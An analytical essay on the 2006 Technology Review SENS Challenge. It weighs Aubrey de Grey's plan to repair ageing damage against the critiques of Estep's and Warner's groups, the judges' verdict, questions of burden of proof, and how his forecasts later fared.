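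In July he announced the prize. The magazine put up $10,000, and the Methuselah Foundation, which de Grey had co-founded, put up the rest. Entrants had to be molecular biologists who worked on ageing, and they had to show that SENS was "so wrong that it was unworthy of learned debate". *Technology Review Announces SENS Challenge*, a post on Fight Aging!, a blog that supports life extension, quotes a further condition that the argument had to convince independent referees. The entrants therefore had the burden of persuasion.

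The five judges included Craig Venter, who had helped sequence the human genome; Nathan Myhrvold, a former chief technology officer of Microsoft; and Rodney Brooks, who ran MIT's artificial intelligence laboratory. The other two ran technology companies, and one of them was also a pathologist.

Warner's group published its attack four months after the prize was announced. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one correspondent recalled advising the group to claim the money. Technology Review received five entries, three of which met the terms. De Grey wrote a rebuttal to each, and the entrants responded.

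### What Estep's group argued

Preston Estep ran a biotechnology company, and most of his eight co-authors worked at universities or research institutes. Their most detailed example was de Grey's plan for preventing cancer. Chromosomes have protective caps called telomeres, which usually get shorter when a cell divides. Most cancers keep growing because an enzyme called telomerase rebuilds the caps. De Grey proposed deleting the genes for telomerase from a large share of the body's cells, so that a cancer's telomeres would run out before it killed the patient. Healthy tissues also need dividing cells, so he would supply new stem cells.

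Estep and colleagues first objected that nobody knew how to do this, which would mean deleting several genes in each of several trillion cells, almost without error. If the method damaged the wrong gene in only one cell in a million, there would be three million mistakes in three trillion cells. Most would be harmless, but a cancer can start from one cell. Gene editing has improved greatly since 2006, but nobody can yet edit nearly every cell in an adult's body.

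Their second objection was that the treatment might do harm even if it worked perfectly:

- Mice without working telomerase had severe defects and shorter lives once their telomeres had shrunk to human length, and they got more of certain cancers.
- About 10% of cancers maintain their telomeres in a different way.
- A 2005 study suggested that one of the genes de Grey wanted to delete has a second job, in getting stem cells to move into action.

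This was evidence against the design, which is a stronger objection than pointing out a missing step. De Grey had told Warner's group that he had always addressed the side effects. But the fresh stem cells were also an untested treatment, and the 2005 study gave a reason to doubt they would work without the gene.

If the telomerase idea fails, somebody might still find another way to prevent cancer, so the objection only slightly weakens the possibility claim. It weakens the forecast much more, because the forecast needed all seven repairs to be ready on time.

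Estep's group also challenged de Grey's list of damage. He had left out mutations in the nucleus that don't cause cancer, arguing that "only cancer matters". They said that the one study he originally cited for this didn't support it, and that its authors had elsewhere argued that such mutations probably do contribute to ageing. He had also left out epimutations, which are changes in how cells switch genes on and off, without giving any evidence about them. If either limits how long we live, repairing the seven kinds of damage on his list might make no significant difference. This objection matters more than the one about telomeres because it concerns the claim that de Grey himself had added.

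### Twenty signs of pseudoscience

The group's main, more general argument was that SENS had most or all of 20 features they listed for pseudoscientific plans to extend life. For example, such a plan depends on a technology that doesn't exist, has an aggressive timetable, and comes from someone without relevant training who accuses his opponents of causing deaths. Feature 15 is that the proposer makes extraordinary claims without enough evidence and challenges opponents to prove him wrong. The group considered the prize an example of this.

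Some of these features are good reasons for caution. If someone misreports the studies he cites, readers who can't check them should trust his summaries less. An aggressive timetable is a reason to doubt the timetable. But several of them would also fit proposals that turned out well. The Wright brothers had no engineering training, and every proposal for an untested technology depends on something that doesn't exist yet.

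The group went further and wrote that any claim of a cure for ageing "must be pseudoscience" until somebody has evidence that it works or a well-supported account of what causes ageing. That is reasonable if "claim of a cure" means a claim to have found one, but not if it also covers a proposal to look for one. De Grey had made the two easy to confuse by writing that each method was either working in a preliminary form or needed only existing technologies.

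They also made the more practical complaint that de Grey hadn't set any intermediate goals. If he treated mice and they died at the usual age, three or four years later nobody would know which repair had failed.

### The argument about a graph

In his rebuttal, de Grey defended leaving out epimutations. He said that Estep's group had cited only one study with measurements at three or more ages, and that its graphs suggested the changes slowed as mice got older, a claim anyone with the paper could check.

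In *Preston Estep et al. Dissent*, Estep answered that the levelling off appeared only in mutant mice. In normal mice the changes kept increasing at every age, in both tissues the study examined. He added that another study they had cited covered human twins of many ages.

If Estep described the graphs correctly, de Grey left out the results least favourable to his argument. But Estep went too far in saying that the normal mice directly contradicted a slowdown, because a quantity can keep rising at a slower rate. To test for a slowdown, you would have to check whether the increases got smaller with age. Even a real slowdown wouldn't show that epimutations are harmless.

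The judges could have asked an expert to look at the graphs. Their published summary didn't mention them, and Estep was justifiably annoyed.

De Grey's supporters focused on whether the project was worth starting. Fight Aging!'s *Further Writing on the SENS Challenge Materials* quotes the commentator Chris Hibbert, who suggested asking whether we know enough to begin, whether the estimated cost is reasonable, and whether there is reason to think that no solution exists within the budget. These are sensible questions, and the first two are for the proponent to answer.

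Warner later argued in an article of his own that SENS was so unlikely to succeed that nobody should pursue it. De Grey disagreed in *SENS is hard, yes, but not too hard to try* (2006), but praised its measured tone. By then they were arguing about how to use researchers' time and money, so the stakes mattered as well as the chance of success.

De Grey estimated that resistance to discussing ageing caused 100,000 deaths a day. With so many lives at stake, even a tiny chance of success could justify funding SENS, but the same argument could justify almost any research on ageing, including the work Warner's colleagues were already doing. So de Grey also had to give reasons to think his plan would speed up progress more than their work would.

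### The verdict

The magazine announced on 11 July 2006 that nobody had won. According to the verdict, which the blogger crabsallover reposted in *Is Defeating Aging Only a Dream?* (2010), the judges unanimously considered Estep's entry the most eloquent, but it hadn't disproved SENS. They also thought de Grey hadn't defended his plan convincingly.

Myhrvold explained the decision on behalf of all five judges. Scientists credit a hypothesis after independent experiments or observations, and most of SENS had had none. It therefore wasn't scientifically verified, but nobody had conclusively disproved it. He placed it in "a middle ground of yet-to-be-tested ideas", which some people might find intriguing and others were free to doubt. He said he would be surprised if most of de Grey's claims were correct, but that proving SENS false would take more research. Venter agreed that Estep's group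 hadn't shown that SENS was unworthy of discussion, and added that its proponents "have not made a compelling case for it".

Brooks was harsher on the challengers, writing that he had "no confidence that they understand engineering". This was a strange criticism of people who had engineered mice and other organisms for years. They had explained that they do this "precisely because we cannot predict the outcome", in direct reply to de Grey's confidence about experiments that nobody had run.

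The magazine still paid its own $10,000 to Estep's group for careful scholarship, and the group said it would donate the money to a charity that funds research on ageing. Bionity reports that the Methuselah Foundation's other co-founder, David Gobel, objected that this payment was outside the terms of the prize and that nobody had consulted the foundation.

Estep rejected the verdict, complaining that the judges weren't experts on ageing. He also said his group hadn't tried to show that SENS was demonstrably wrong, because this is "extremely difficult to do with an untested plan". That was true, but the terms of the competition they had entered included the word "wrong".

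### What the wording did to the burden of proof

The prize's wording combines two standards: that the plan is wrong, and that it is unworthy of debate. A plan is wrong if its treatments would fail, or would work but not be enough. It can be unworthy of debate without anyone having shown that it is wrong, for example because it is too vague to discuss. Estep's group mostly argued that SENS was unworthy of debate, and Myhrvold mostly answered that they hadn't proved it false. An article in Live Science made the task sound even harder by saying that entrants had to show that SENS was "scientifically impossible", which would have required an argument against every possible way of repairing the damage.

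A blogger quoted in Fight Aging!'s *Commentary on the SENS Challenge Results From Around the Blogosphere* (2006) asked how anyone could prove a plan unworthy of learned debate by engaging in learned debate. She called this an apparent tripwire, but it can be done, just as a journal editor can read a paper closely and decide that nobody else needs to read it.

The French gerontologist Éric Le Bourg argued in 2013 that it is a logical confusion to place the burden of proof on a hypothesis's opponents. He was right about de Grey's own claims. De Grey had to support his claim that seven repairs would be enough, even if no critic entered the competition. But Estep's group also had claims to support, because it had gone beyond expressing doubt. It had called SENS pseudoscience and said that most of the evidence contradicted the plan's key claims.

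The prize was a reasonable way to get specialists to put their criticisms in writing, and nobody had to enter. Supporters would be shifting the burden of proof if they treated the unclaimed money as evidence for SENS. In Fight Aging!'s *Aubrey de Grey on the SENS Challenge Result*, de Grey said a popular conclusion was that some of his colleagues had been unwise to criticise SENS so outspokenly. That was fair comment on the critics, but it wasn't evidence about whether his treatments would work.

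The lack of a winner is weak evidence even about whether SENS deserved discussion. Suppose you thought beforehand that there was a 50% chance it did. The chance that nobody would win was perhaps 98% if SENS deserved discussion, and still perhaps 70% if it didn't, because few specialists entered, the judges worked in other fields, and the standard was unclear. The likelihood ratio is 0.98 / 0.7 = 1.4, which raises your 50% to about 58%.

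De Grey had already found a better way to settle part of the dispute. He had bet the biochemist Bruce Ames that by October 2005 somebody would have got cultured cells to make all 13 mitochondrial proteins from genes in the nucleus. Estep and colleagues report that by mid-2006 nobody had announced this and there had been virtually no progress. The bet was on a specific result by a specific date, so nobody had to decide what was worthy of debate. Its outcome also gave a reason to doubt his longer forecasts, since he had been too optimistic about a single early step in cultured cells.

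### How the forecast turned out

De Grey's ten-year forecast for mice ended in about 2015. Nobody had all seven repairs fully working in mice by then, so the forecast was wrong. His forecast for humans allowed another ten years, until about 2025. Nobody had the treatments working in people by then either, although he had said only that it "might" take that long.

He could reply that the plan never got adequate funding. The Week's *Mr. Immortality* gives a version of the forecast that depended on such funding, and a conditional forecast isn't wrong if its condition is never met. But without a figure for "adequate", he could blame any failure on too little money. The passage that Estep's group quoted from the BBC also had no such condition.

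He later gave probabilities instead. In Fight Aging!'s *The Actuarial Press Interviews Aubrey de Grey*, he put the chance of success within 20 to 25 years at about 50%, with at least a 10% chance that it would take more than a century. These estimates are easier to defend, but they will be harder to check because a single outcome can't show whether 50% was the right figure.

One of the seven repairs, removing senescent cells, has done fairly well. *Why We Can Thrive past Seventy‐Five*, an essay from 2025, lists it among the approaches that have lengthened animals' lives. Warner's group could no longer say that nothing on de Grey's list had ever lengthened an animal's life. *Cellular Senescence* notes that many people dismiss SENS as science fiction, but considers treatments aimed at senescent cells one of the most promising ways to extend life. For example, drugs that block the enzyme glutaminase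 can kill these cells in a dish.

This supports one repair but gives little evidence about the other six, or about whether all seven together would be enough. Some of the essay's other examples raise problems for de Grey's claims. Researchers have extended the remaining lives of old animals by epigenetic reprogramming, which resets how cells switch genes on and off. De Grey had left epigenetic changes off his list. If reversing them is what helps these animals, Estep's group was right that the list was incomplete, though reprogramming may also work in other ways. In another of the essay's examples, silencing one gene involved in insulin signalling nearly doubled the life of a worm. De Grey had said that interfering with metabolism could postpone the effects of ageing only modestly. He may still be right about people, since a worm lives for only a few weeks.

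Gerontologists now often use a different list, the hallmarks of ageing. *SENS vs. the hallmarks of aging* (2025) treats both lists as prominent answers to the problem that ageing has many connected causes. The hallmarks classify the processes that drive decline, while SENS recommends repairing the damage. The lists overlap on senescent cells, mitochondria and stem cells, but the hallmarks also include epigenetic changes and telomere shortening, which de Grey's cancer treatment would have allowed to continue. A detailed comparison in an academic journal also suggests that SENS was worth debating, whether or not it was right.

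De Grey's comparison with Ford implies that testing repairs one at a time can't settle whether the whole set would work. Testing every combination of the seven repairs would take 2⁷ = 128 groups of mice, which is impractical, but researchers could learn a good deal from nine. One group would get no treatment, one would get all seven repairs, and each of the other seven groups would go without a different repair. If the mice without stem cells died as early as the untreated ones, the stem cells would be essential. If all the treated groups died at the usual age, the set as a whole would have failed, although researchers would still have to check whether each treatment had removed its own kind of damage. This would answer much of Estep's complaint that nobody would learn anything from a failed experiment. Researchers can't run the full experiment until all seven repairs exist, but they could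 start with two or three.

### Who owed what, and who supplied it

| Who | What they claimed | What they owed | What they supplied |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Grey | Seven repairs could stop people dying of old age. | A mechanism for each repair, and evidence that the list of damage was complete | An outline of each mechanism, but poor support for leaving out epimutations and mutations that don't cause cancer |
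| De Grey | Researchers should develop the repairs and try them together. | Evidence that the first steps were worth their cost, and tests that could fail | Enough to justify studying some of the repairs, but too few intermediate goals |
| De Grey | All the parts would work in mice within ten years. | An argument for the date | Optimism about existing technologies, and the date passed without success |
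| Warner and colleagues | SENS was too implausible to take seriously. | Reasons that applied to the whole plan | A good reason to doubt the forecast, and a weaker one to reject every part |
| Estep and colleagues | SENS was pseudoscience and unworthy of learned debate. | Evidence that it failed as a whole | Strong objections to the cancer treatment and to the completeness of the list, but no proof that the other repairs would fail |
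| *Technology Review* and the judges | Nobody had met the terms of the prize. | A clear standard, and a ruling on the main factual disputes | Reasons for the verdict, but an unclear standard and nothing about the disputed graphs |
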